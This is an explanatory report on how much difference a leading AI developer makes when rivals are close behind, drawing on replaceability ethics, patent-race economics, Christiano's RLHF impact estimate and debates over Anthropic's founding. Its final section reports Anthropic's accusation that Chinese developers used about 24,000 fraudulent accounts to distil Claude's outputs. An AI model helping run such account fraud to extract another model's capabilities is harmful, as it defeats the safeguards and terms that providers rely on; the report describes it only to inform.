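# How much difference an AI developer makes when its rivals are close behind

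## What it means to say that a rival would have done it anyway

When somebody praises or blames one of the companies competing to build the most capable AI systems for what it has built, a common reply is that another company would have built it anyway. The companies reason this way too. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that part of what keeps them going is the thought "If we don't do it, somebody else will" (openparliament.ca). The reply contains a factual claim about what would have happened without the company, and people draw moral and practical conclusions from that claim. The claim may be false, and even if it is true, the conclusions may not follow.

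This report uses one invented example throughout. On 1 January a developer finishes a model that can find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them without human help. Software firms can use it to repair their own products, and criminals could use it to break into other people's. Observers believe that a second developer is six months away from a model that can do the same. The *leader* is the first developer to reach a given capability. A *rival* is another developer working towards it. The *frontier* is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date, so on 1 January the leader's new model sets it.

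Six months is a realistic figure. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research organisation combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score and found Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, around seven months ahead of the trend. (Being ahead of a trend is not quite the same as being ahead of a particular rival, but the order of magnitude is right.)

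### The surgeon and her replacement

Much of the vocabulary comes from writing on career choice, where the stock example is a surgeon. The blog post *Replaceability* (2012) estimates that a surgeon who performs perhaps two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, will perform about 4,000 in her career. If she retires at 47, her colleagues work somewhat more, the hospital hires someone, and other surgeons save the 2,000 people she would have saved in the rest of her career.

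In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) calculates the difference a worker makes by subtracting what her replacement would have achieved from what she achieves. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week, and whoever would otherwise have had the job would have saved nine, the difference she makes is one life a week.

A leading AI developer's *counterfactual difference* is the outcome with its contribution minus the outcome there would have been without it. The developer's *replaceability* is how similar the outcome would have been without it, so high replaceability means a small counterfactual difference.

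The surgeon's replacement can step in almost immediately, but a rival developer would take longer to reach the same capability. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar point when it warns that in crowded fields someone else would probably have done the same work "soon afterwards". Much of an AI leader's effect is therefore to make a capability arrive earlier. *Time saved* is the interval between the date the leader reaches the capability and the date it would have arrived without the leader. In the invented case, the leader saved six months if the second date is 1 July. Calculating what those months are worth requires a formula, which this report gives alongside the view that relies on it.

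How much difference a leading developer makes depends on how its rival would have handled the model, as well as when the rival would have built it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person but damages the person's spine, when the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery. The bystander does visible good but still leaves things worse. A leader that beats a more careful rival by six months could do the same.

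80,000 Hours partly retracted the surgeon argument in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The article still holds that a surgeon's true impact is smaller than the good she does directly, but points out that the argument does not show how much smaller. Even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a large harm. The size of the reduction is hard to know because the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the best candidate may be much better than the next one, and the person who loses out does something useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours apologised for having sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view" and for correcting it late.

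Each of these complications has a counterpart in the invented case. The rival may run out of money before it finishes, or it may finish with a worse model. It may also respond to losing by moving its researchers and chips to a different problem, in which case the world gets something else sooner than it otherwise would have.

### Credit, blame and the next decision

People use "a rival would have done it anyway" to answer three questions: how much credit the leading developer deserves for the good, how much blame it deserves for the harm, and what it should do next. Answering one does not answer the others, but people often switch between them when arguing about AI developers.

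Suppose that by June software firms have used the leader's model to fix thousands of security holes. Experiments in *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) suggest that most people would give the leader less credit if they knew that a rival was close behind. Participants read simpler stories about villages where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. One village had three other carpenters, three other blacksmiths and only one other tailor, any of whom might have been too busy to help. The three builders had contributed equally, but participants tended to hold a person more responsible the harder that person was to replace.

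Wu and Gerstenberg's model is based on the probability that the ship would not have been built without the person in question. If each craftsperson has a 0.4 chance of being free, the value that best fitted the judgements about craftspeople in their first experiment, the chance that none of the three spare carpenters could have come is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The chance that the one spare tailor could not have come is 60 per cent. The experiments provide evidence about how people assign credit, but they don't establish whether people are right to assign it that way. Every ship in the experiments was built, so the results cover only successes.

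The leader may still be to blame for a harm that a rival's model would have made possible later. Suppose that criminals use the leader's model to empty bank accounts in March, and the leader replies that the criminals would have had the rival's model in July. 80,000 Hours answers that sort of defence by arguing that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot that person just before he does. MacAskill, who is friendlier to replaceability arguments, also notes that causing a harm is generally thought worse than producing an equal benefit is good. His example is that it does not seem right to cause the foreseen deaths of 100 civilians in order to save 101 others. He adds that a replacement may harm different people. The customers who lost their savings in March might not have been the July victims, in which case they would have kept their savings if the criminals had had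 to wait for the rival's model.

People still find the excuse compelling. Wu and Gerstenberg describe an earlier experiment by Falk and Szech in which more participants were willing to have a mouse killed for a fixed sum when trading in a market than when deciding alone. A trader in a market can think that somebody else would have made the deal.

The career literature was written to answer the remaining question of what the leader should do next. MacAskill says that he is asking what a person has most altruistic reason to do, and sets aside what the person is obliged to do. He does not ask how much thanks the surgeon is owed when she retires, so his subtraction does not answer that question.

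AI developers and governments have used replaceability mostly in this practical way. In a May 2015 message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, and that if it was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the company's existence as a similar bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause, saying that "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

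Even as a guide to action, the argument has a known difficulty. MacAskill discusses Bernard Williams's example of George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job in a factory that makes them. If George declines, a more zealous chemist will take the job and the work will go faster. Williams thought George still had a strong ethical reason to refuse. MacAskill grants this for the sake of argument, though he thinks many careers are unlike George's. George's choice is very close in structure to Anthropic's bet.

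A developer that acts on the argument can still take responsibility for the results. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the words of its title in defending the company's "race to the top", and that he said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. If the leader in the invented case also held its model back for four months, the public would get it on 1 May, two months before the rival's expected date. For anything that depends on public use, the leader's advantage would shrink from six months to two.

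### Why the rival's arrival does not reveal the time saved

Let the invented case run on. The rival finishes its model on 1 July, exactly as observers expected. *Follow time* is the interval actually observed between the leader's arrival and the rival's, and here it is six months. It does not follow that the leader saved six months, because the rival did its work in a world that had the leader in it. The same follow time fits very different histories:

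| What lay behind the rival's arrival on 1 July | Follow time | Arrival had the leader never existed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival learned nothing from the leader and lost nothing to it | 6 months | 1 July, the same year | 6 months |
| The leader's progress persuaded the rival's investors to pay for a far larger project | 6 months | 1 January, two years later | 24 months |
| The leader had earlier hired away several of the rival's best engineers | 6 months | 1 February, the same year | 1 month |
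| The leader had hired away nearly the whole team | 6 months | 1 November, the year before | minus 2 months |

In the bottom row, the leader came first but still delayed the capability. The table also leaves out other developers. If a third company would have finished in April but dropped its project when it heard the leader's news, the time saved in the top row falls to three months, even though nothing about the rival has changed.

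Follow time can at least be observed, but the observer has to decide what counts as catching up. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* collects tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On expert cybersecurity tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos scored 68.6, a gap within the margin of uncertainty. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software vulnerabilities, Mythos produced 157 working attacks of the intended kind and GPT-5.5 produced 120. The rival had caught up if judged by the Institute's tasks, but perhaps not if judged by ExploitGym.

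There is also more than one way to imagine events without the leader's contribution. Wu and Gerstenberg observe that people sometimes imagine a person acting differently and sometimes imagine another person in the same place, and that the law uses both comparisons for different purposes. The choice of comparison can change the rival's finishing date by a year or more. In the second row of the table, the rival would have needed until January two years later if the leader had never existed. If the leader exists, finishes its model on 1 January and locks it away, the rival already has its investors' money and might finish in the autumn. The January date is the relevant one for judging everything the leader has contributed, and the autumn date for deciding whether to release the finished model. The leader can therefore have made a very large difference by existing, even if withholding its model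 would now make only a few months' difference.

Neither date will ever appear in a record. This matters less with surgeons, because they retire all the time and anyone can watch what hospitals do next. Wu and Gerstenberg could tell their participants how many spare carpenters a village had. But nobody can remove an AI developer from history and run the years again. The six months that observers believed in on 1 January were a forecast, and the six months on 1 July were an observation. However good those two numbers are, the time saved is an inference, as is every estimate of replaceability.

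### Three views of the invented case

On one view, the leader gets credit only for the time it saved. If it released a model in January and a rival would have released a similar one in July, the security holes that firms closed with the leader's model between those months count as its doing. Those they would have closed with the rival's model from July onwards do not. The leader's credit then depends on how long the world would otherwise have waited. Estimating that means asking whether discoveries usually have a second, independent discoverer and whether observers can tell how close a rival is.

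Another view holds that rivals are close because of the leader. Altman's email is an example, since he gave the prospect of Google getting there first as a reason to start a competing project. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* mentions people who said they were so scared of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that they felt they had no choice but to found their own frontier AI companies. A contributor to the online discussion *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* argues that the leading laboratories pursued artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, when the rest of the field treated the subject as taboo and hardly anyone else was working towards it. People who hold this view can accept the subtraction but dispute the number that goes into it, which depends on how much of the rival's progress came from the leader,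 through its example, its published methods or the money it attracted.

On the remaining view, the leader's credit does not depend on whether a rival was close behind. It depends on what the leader contributed, knew and intended. The leader built the model that the firms used, and a rival's nearly finished model does not change that. Wu and Gerstenberg note, citing earlier work, that in some cases several agents can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. Someone who holds this view could accept any row of the table and still give the leader the same credit. The view differs from the other two on whether the missing date affects credit at all, and no measurement of the gap between developers could settle that.

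## The view that a developer deserves credit only for the time it saved

The economist Joseph Stiglitz is best known for explaining how markets work when buyers and sellers have different information. In *Economic Foundations of Intellectual Property Rights* (2008), he writes that somebody else would almost surely have made similar discoveries, maybe the next day or maybe ten years later. He thinks that he gave society the same knowledge sooner, and that society should reward a discoverer only for that.

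This view applies MacAskill's subtraction to dates. In his example, a charity worker's replacement starts at once and does slightly worse work. A discoverer's replacement does much the same work later, so the subtraction leaves mostly the time saved. Anyone who rejects the view has to explain why a developer that beats its rival by a day should get as much credit as one that beats it by ten years.

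### Races in which the winner takes everything

Economists have studied what happens when rewards ignore the length of the lead. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that society gains nothing when a second team makes the same discovery, yet the first team collects nearly the whole reward. Patents have this effect by law, but the first firm to develop a product often takes much of the market without one. Scientists treat priority in the same way. Dasgupta and Maskin quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who thought that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, Linus Pauling would almost certainly have found it very soon. If Medawar was right, Watson and Crick saved the world a short wait and got the credit for the whole discovery. (Whether most discoveries have a Pauling close behind is a separate question.)

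The winner takes everything partly because, as Dasgupta and Maskin note, it is often impossible to find out afterwards how far behind the losers were. Stiglitz concedes that his own proposal has the same problem, since in general nobody can determine when an innovation would otherwise have occurred.

Stiglitz gives the human genome as an example. By the early 1990s it seemed clear that an international project would decode the genome within a few years. Private firms still spent heavily to get there at most a year sooner, because whoever first identified a gene could patent it. One of them, Myriad, patented a gene linked to breast cancer, and the test for it then cost several thousand dollars. Stiglitz thinks the public gained very little from getting the results earlier and paid a great deal for it. Hirshleifer (1971) had already made the general point that a person can profit from having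 information before others do, even if the information has no social use.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled such races mathematically. Identical firms each decide how much to spend, spending more makes a firm likely to finish sooner, and the first to finish wins the prize. In Dasgupta and Maskin's later model, each firm spends more than would be best for society, because losing is far worse for the firm than for everyone else. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also conclude that competition can make research faster than it should be.

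Yoram Barzel's 1968 model shows that a race to be first can cancel the whole benefit to society. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* illustrates the model with farmers in the East who can claim an empty plot in the West by occupying it first. The labour and equipment needed for a farm would earn 200 a year in the East. In the West they would earn 200 in one particular year, 10 more in each successive year after it and 10 less in each successive year before it. The best time to move is the year in which the two returns are equal, but a farmer who waits until then will find the plot taken. Somebody is therefore willing to move a year early and accept 190 at first, somebody else will move a year before that, and so on. If farmers discount future income at 10 per cent a year, the race ends with someone occupying the plot ten years too early, when it earns only 100. The losses of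 the early years then cancel the whole later gain, so society is no better off for having the farm.

Kitch's *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* reports that Barzel suggested auctioning the exclusive right to develop a technological opportunity, so that nobody had to race for it. No such auction exists for AI capabilities. If a leader spends much more to develop a capability six months sooner, it has contributed the value of those six months minus the extra cost.

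### How to calculate what the months are worth

Let v(t) be the value per month that the world gets from the capability, t months after the leader's date. Benefits count as positive and harms as negative. Without the leader, the same flow of value would begin at month T. If the two histories are the same from month T onwards, everything after that date cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the sum of v(t) from 0 to T:

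contribution = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt

In the invented case T is six months. If the capability is worth $1 billion a month, the leader contributed $6 billion, however many years people go on using it.

The formula needs care when a capability takes time to spread. Suppose that its value climbs steadily from nothing to $1 billion a month over the first year. In the first six months, the leader's model yields only $1.5 billion in total. Without the leader, the rival's model would have started the same climb in July, so monthly value would have been lower until that model also reached $1 billion a month. The total difference is again $6 billion, because the leader made the entire climb happen six months earlier. Counting only the value produced before July would miss three-quarters of that difference.

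A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows T. The simplest way to allow for this, and the one that Loury used, is to assume that the rival is equally likely to finish in any given month if it has not finished already. With a chance of about 11 per cent a month, the rival is as likely as not to arrive within six months, so the median is still six. The average wait is longer:

| Months after the leader | Chance that one rival has still not arrived | Chance that neither of two rivals has arrived |
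|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 12 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 18 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 24 | 6.3% | 0.4% |

Each month without a rival adds $1 billion to the leader's contribution, so the expected contribution is $1 billion times the chance that the rival is still absent, added up over all future months. If r is the monthly rate of arrival, the chance that the rival is still absent after t months is e^(−rt). That chance is one half at six months, so r = 0.693 ÷ 6, or about 0.116 a month. Adding up e^(−rt) over all future time gives 1/r, or 8.7 months, so the leader's expected contribution is $8.7 billion. Putting the six-month median into the first formula would give only $6 billion. The average wait is longer than the median because a rival can arrive at most six months before the median but years after it.

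If a second rival has the same chances and works independently, the wait ends when either one arrives. The chance that neither has arrived after six months is one half times one half, or one quarter. The rates of arrival add up to 2r, so the average wait halves to 4.3 months. The leader's expected contribution falls from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion, even though it has done nothing differently. A third such rival would reduce it to $2.9 billion.

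Both assumptions behind these figures are doubtful for AI. Doraszelski (2003) explains that in models with a constant rate of arrival, what a firm has learned from past research does not affect its present chances. But a rival that has spent five months training a model is surely closer to finishing than one that began yesterday. If the chance of arrival rises as the work goes on, very long waits become rarer and the average moves back towards the median. Even a small chance that no rival was near, however, would push the average up again.

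Rivals are also unlikely to be independent. Dasgupta and Maskin find that competing teams choose projects that are too similar, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If two AI developers are waiting for the same shipment of chips, the second shortens the expected wait by much less than the calculation implies. If both would finish on the same day, the second makes no difference and the figure stays at $8.7 billion.

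### If the replacement would have been better or worse

The first formula also assumes that the rival's model would be as good as the leader's. If the rival's model would have been worth w(t) a month instead of v(t), the leader's contribution is the sum of v(t) up to month T plus the sum of v(t) − w(t) from T onwards. If the values of the two models had the same ten-to-nine ratio as MacAskill's charity worker and her replacement, the rival's model would yield $0.9 billion a month. If the rival took two years after July to close that gap, the leader's contribution would rise from $6 billion to $8.4 billion.

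A better rival usually doesn't lower the figure for benefits by the same amount, because users can switch. Dasgupta and Maskin set the value to society at the better of the two results, so a worse model that arrived first doesn't reduce that value later, as long as the better one still arrives. Harms are different because criminals also choose between the models, and they will choose the one with the weaker safeguards. If the leader's model refuses to attack banks and the rival's does not, the leader's caution protects the banks only until July.

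### George's job and the careful developer

This reasoning leads to an uncomfortable conclusion in Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who is reluctant to work on weapons but needs a job to support his family. Suppose George would take 18 months to finish a weapon, and the more zealous chemist who would otherwise get the job would take 12. Every month with the weapon is a harm, so George would prevent six months of harm by taking the job and working slowly, and under the formula he should take it.

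Williams accepted that the arithmetic could favour taking the job, but he thought it could still fail to settle what George should do, because a person who must drop his deepest convictions whenever the sums go against them is no longer acting on his own convictions. MacAskill looks for cases where that kind of worry is weaker, such as an engineer at an oil or chemicals company whose products add to climate change. If she refuses the job, someone else will take it, so she makes people worse off only if the company emits more with her than with her replacement. If she also gives much of her salary to good causes, the people she is supposed to be harming may all be better off because she took the job.

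Anthropic applies the argument to a whole company when it bets on having safety-focused developers at the frontier. The best support for this is MacAskill's comparison between charity workers and donors. In his example, a graduate named Sophie could earn $150,000 a year and give away two-thirds of it. Somebody else would have done her job but probably would not have made the donations, so she gets less credit for the job and almost full credit for the donations. A careful AI developer can likewise reason that its models would have existed within months anyway, so it is responsible for only a few months of the danger they bring. By the same reasoning, it can claim nearly full credit for its safety research, which its rivals would not have done.

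George's case differs from the developer's, however, because his laboratory has only one post, and if he takes it the zealous chemist cannot. When a careful AI developer enters the field, its careless rival keeps working and still finishes in July, so the world gets both a careful model and a careless one. To have the effect George has by accepting the job, the careful developer must take customers, money or staff that would have gone to the careless one, or change how the careless one behaves. 80,000 Hours also warns that taking up harmful work can encourage others to do the same.

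### A researcher's estimate of his own effect

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, tried to work out how much he had accelerated AI between 2017 and 2020. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. He wanted the method for safety research, but it also makes AI systems more useful and profitable, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT. Critics therefore said he had brought dangerous AI closer.

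Christiano assumed that without him somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once there was money in it, and that until then developers could have got much of the benefit by training models to imitate good answers. Compared with that, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not among the top ten.

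Readers disputed the comparison more than the arithmetic. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment in AI. The commenter also did not accept that others were about to do the same, since the only other leading developer with a comparable RLHF programme was Anthropic, and many of its people had come from OpenAI.

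Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, when the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He said people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, than to credit it with the whole $10 billion. When they did this, Christiano put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, and the commenter put it at eight to sixteen. Their estimates still differed by at least a factor of two, but they had agreed to measure the effect in time saved.

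For a while, Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to provide some direct evidence of what would have happened without Christiano's method, RLHF. The chatbot behaved so badly that the commenter thought it commercially hopeless, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since older models that also lacked RLHF did not repeat themselves as much.

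The commenter also recalled, with some doubt about the details, that people who worked on RLHF used to defend it differently. In earlier conversations, they had said that the work might well not happen without them, and that it would do little harm because it would make little commercial difference. Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to happen, and that doing it earlier was useful because safety researchers could then start on the next problem. That is consistent, provided that he counts the harms of RLHF arriving earlier as well as the benefits, since if it arrived early enough to help safety research, it also helped everyone who wanted to build more powerful models.

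He conceded that the early start had been worth less than he hoped. Most of the follow-up methods did not work well on models of GPT-3's size, and he had expected some of them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. The early start did save months, but in the formula v(t) was small for safety, because researchers could not yet do much with the models they had.

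Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from Christiano's assumption, arguing that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had been neutral. The reply was that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that in most of science and engineering, speeding things up is the main effect any work has.

### When arriving first has lasting effects

The time-saved formula works only if the histories with and without the developer become the same once the rival arrives. Stiglitz himself gives reasons to doubt that they do. He thinks a monopoly, once established, can easily last, whereas the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that new firms keep displacing old monopolies. Customers stay because switching is costly, or because a product is more useful when many other people use it. Stiglitz's main example is Microsoft, whose market power outlived the practices that created it.

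An early American car patent shows how large such effects can be when the time saved is close to zero and the formula therefore counts almost none of them. According to Stiglitz, the patent, granted in 1895, covered any self-propelled four-wheeled vehicle. People in Europe had arguably had the idea already, so the inventor may not have brought the car forward by a day. He did not intend to develop one either. He used the patent to form a cartel, which most car companies joined, and which wanted to sell expensive cars for limited uses. Henry Ford wanted to sell a cheap car to everybody, and had to win a court case to do so. Stiglitz thinks that if Ford had lost, the car as we know it would have come much later.

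Standards can last in the same way. Dasgupta and Maskin discuss the first countries to build railways, which laid narrow tracks and later had to compete with countries that had laid better, broader ones. They defend the early builders on the grounds that these countries had the use of their railways in the meantime, which may have been worth more than the later disadvantage.

Even a small lasting effect can outweigh the time saved. In the earlier example, the leader contributed $6 billion by arriving six months early. If its arrival also set a standard that made the capability 2 per cent more valuable for as long as the standard lasted, that would add $20 million a month, which would equal the value of the six months after 25 years. If the standard made the capability 2 per cent less valuable, the loss would cancel the gain over the same period. AI models go out of date far sooner than railway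 tracks, so an advantage in quality is unlikely to last that long. Habits, such as whether developers let outsiders test a model before releasing it, last longer.

Some evidence from patents suggests that losing a race changes what the loser does next. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) reports that winners did 14 per cent more follow-up innovation, while losers were almost three times as likely to abandon their invention. Losers who carried on had to find a technical route around the winner's patent. The effect is probably smaller in AI, where the leader has no legal right to stop a rival from building a model with the same capability.

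In theory, the loser may give up even without a patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* analyses a race in which a firm's chance of success depends only on how long it has been working, and in which both firms would lose money if neither dropped out. Any head start, however small, then makes the follower quit. Suppose this happened in the invented case, with the leader starting one day before its rival. The rival would never finish, so an observer would never see it catch up and might credit the leader with the entire capability. Yet without the leader, the rival would have stayed in the race and been ready about a day later, so the leader saved only about one day.

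The leader changed which developer ended up with the capability. If the leader is careful and the rival would have sold its model to anyone, the leader's one-day lead permanently kept a model without safeguards off the market. A careless leader, however, would have driven out a developer that would have done better. Anthropic's case for being at the frontier depends much more on such effects than on how many months ahead of a rival it is.

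## The view that rivals are close because of the leader

People who use the time-saved formula usually assume that the rival would arrive on the same date without the leader. But a rival that has spent years reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff and using its products would probably have taken longer on its own. Similarly, a cyclist who rides in another's slipstream may finish one second behind, but would have been minutes slower alone.

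Let F be the follow time and S the number of months by which the leader's existence brought the rival's date forward. If nobody else was closer than the rival, then

time saved = F + S

In the invented case F is six months. If the rival would have needed nine more months without the leader, the leader saved fifteen. At $1 billion a month, it contributed $15 billion instead of $6 billion. (S is negative if the leader mostly held the rival back.)

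The same calculation applies to harms. A leader that says criminals would have had the rival's model in July anyway is assuming that S is zero. If S is nine months, the criminals would have had to wait until April of the following year. Most people who argue that rivals are close because of the leader are critics of AI companies, and they are more interested in rebutting that excuse than in giving the leader extra credit.

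### The case against Anthropic's founders

The critics' main example is the group that left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic. The founders said they would put safety first. Some people in the AI safety community now regard them as moderate accelerationists who sped up AI development while giving safety as their reason.

Dario Amodei had co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. In January 2020, Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic also published a paper on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Anyone who read the paper could see that spending more would probably produce better models. The team justified this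 work partly by saying that another company would soon have scaled up language models if OpenAI had not.

In reply, the critics point to what other companies were doing. Google had invented the Transformer, the design behind the GPT models. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that after GPT-3 came out, the head of Google Research urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model. Google's leaders did not act on this until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. Meta's leaders turned down similar requests from their own researchers. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an expensive technology without saying exactly what it would be good for. One critic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

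Christiano's estimate for his own work at OpenAI was a few days. Much of the difference between his estimate and the critic's arises because Christiano considered what would have happened without one researcher, while the critic considered what would have happened without the whole company. A company can be very hard to replace even if it could have managed without any one of its employees.

Defenders of Anthropic doubt that releasing products earlier brings breakthroughs earlier. In 2023 a critic guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had brought very powerful AI three to five months closer, mostly because competition had made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early. A defender objected that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its research would have continued, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much when it came out. The critic thought very powerful AI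 had, if anything, been brought forward by more months than the products had, because earlier investment pays for chips and attracts staff, which speed up all later work.

The defender has the stronger argument on this last point. If every step of a process happens three months earlier, the process ends three months earlier, no matter how much each step speeds up the next. The early release could have moved the end forward by more than that only if it brought in money or people that would otherwise never have come.

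Christiano has given another reason to think that early work saves less time than it seems to. If developers had started scaling later, they would have had more and better chips available and could have caught up quickly. AI researchers call this unused capacity a hardware overhang. Critics answer that some of those chips would not have existed, because OpenAI's demand led Microsoft to build data centres and Nvidia to expand production. Both effects are plausible, and neither side has convincingly estimated their size.

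In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin rejects the assumption that the capability has to arrive at all. He answers "Nope" to the claim that artificial general intelligence is coming "whether you like it or not". He argues that whether companies are free to build it depends on how little most people know about the danger. If he is right, there may be no arrival date to subtract in the formula.

The size of S also depends on the year. The defender in the 2023 exchange had worried in mid-2022 that a careful new company would speed up the race, but worried less after ChatGPT brought everyone into it anyway. Some critics think that a few people who take the idea of superhuman AI seriously still supply the plans everyone else follows. But in 2020 OpenAI was one of very few companies betting heavily on large language models, while in 2026 it has many competitors. Even if S was several years for GPT-3,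 it could be a few weeks for a model finished today.

### Knowing that it can be done

A leader's work reaches its rivals through at least five channels. It proves that something can be done, it leaves public clues to the method, it provides a finished model to learn from, its staff change employers, and its success attracts money and new firms. (Theft is another, and Soviet spies used it against the American atomic bomb project.)

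Just knowing that an approach works is valuable, because researchers spend much of their time on approaches that fail. A developer with that knowledge can move its people and chips from those to the one that works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once someone had shown it was possible.

The best-known case in AI is o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. It was the first reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers had reasoning models within months, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released R1 in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It estimates ten times as many for o1 but calls that figure speculative, because it assumed that OpenAI started from its existing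 model GPT-4o and added little further training.

The ratio does not measure how much DeepSeek saved by going second, because both figures leave out the experiments that led up to the final model, where knowing that such a model is possible helps most. DeepSeek was also known for efficient methods before R1, so part of the difference may come from its own skill.

Speed is no better as a guide. Epoch AI passes on a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is true, perhaps the announcement gave away nearly everything, in which case S is large. But two weeks is very little time to build something from nothing, so Anthropic may have been working on the same idea already, in which case S is close to zero. A fast follower looks the same from outside in both cases. (OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so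 the real interval was longer.)

### Working out the method from public clues

A rival that knows what the leader has built can often work out how to build it. For example, OpenAI once added a feature that let its GPT models insert text into the middle of a passage, which was puzzling because a GPT model writes only from left to right. An outside observer guessed a method from the announcement alone. Developers could cut each training text into three parts, move the middle part to the end, and put a marker in front of it. The model would then learn to write the middle after seeing both sides, and developers could produce as much of this training data as they liked.

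AlphaFold 2, a much larger example, is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Its results in a 2020 competition were far better than anyone else's. Academics built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. According to Epoch AI, they knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the detailed architecture or the training methods. DeepMind published those in July 2021, on the same day that the academics published theirs.

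The copy, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 per cent on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took roughly half the computing power of AlphaFold 2, so a lack of resources may explain part of the gap. The academics specialised in protein structure and would have kept improving their methods anyway, but it is hard to believe that they would have reached 80 per cent by July 2021 if DeepMind had never entered the competition. If they would have needed another two years, then treating the seven months they took to follow DeepMind as the time it saved would miss about three-quarters of its contribution.

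Leaders also build on what others publish. OpenAI built GPT on Google's Transformer, so if a rival's progress counts partly towards the leader, a good part of OpenAI's counts towards Google. Critics who blame Anthropic's founders for the race that followed GPT-3 rarely also blame the Transformer's inventors. They could reply that the founders knew what they were starting and the inventors did not, but the subtraction does not account for knowledge or intention.

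### Training on the leader's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains the weaker model to answer the same way. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts and train on the grades. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms of use forbid it.

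OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this after R1 came out, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic made the most detailed accusations so far in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. The last column below converts the exchange counts into tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI borrows from the analyst Nathan Lambert.

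| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the operators were after | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, use of tools and computers, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of tools | 130 billion |

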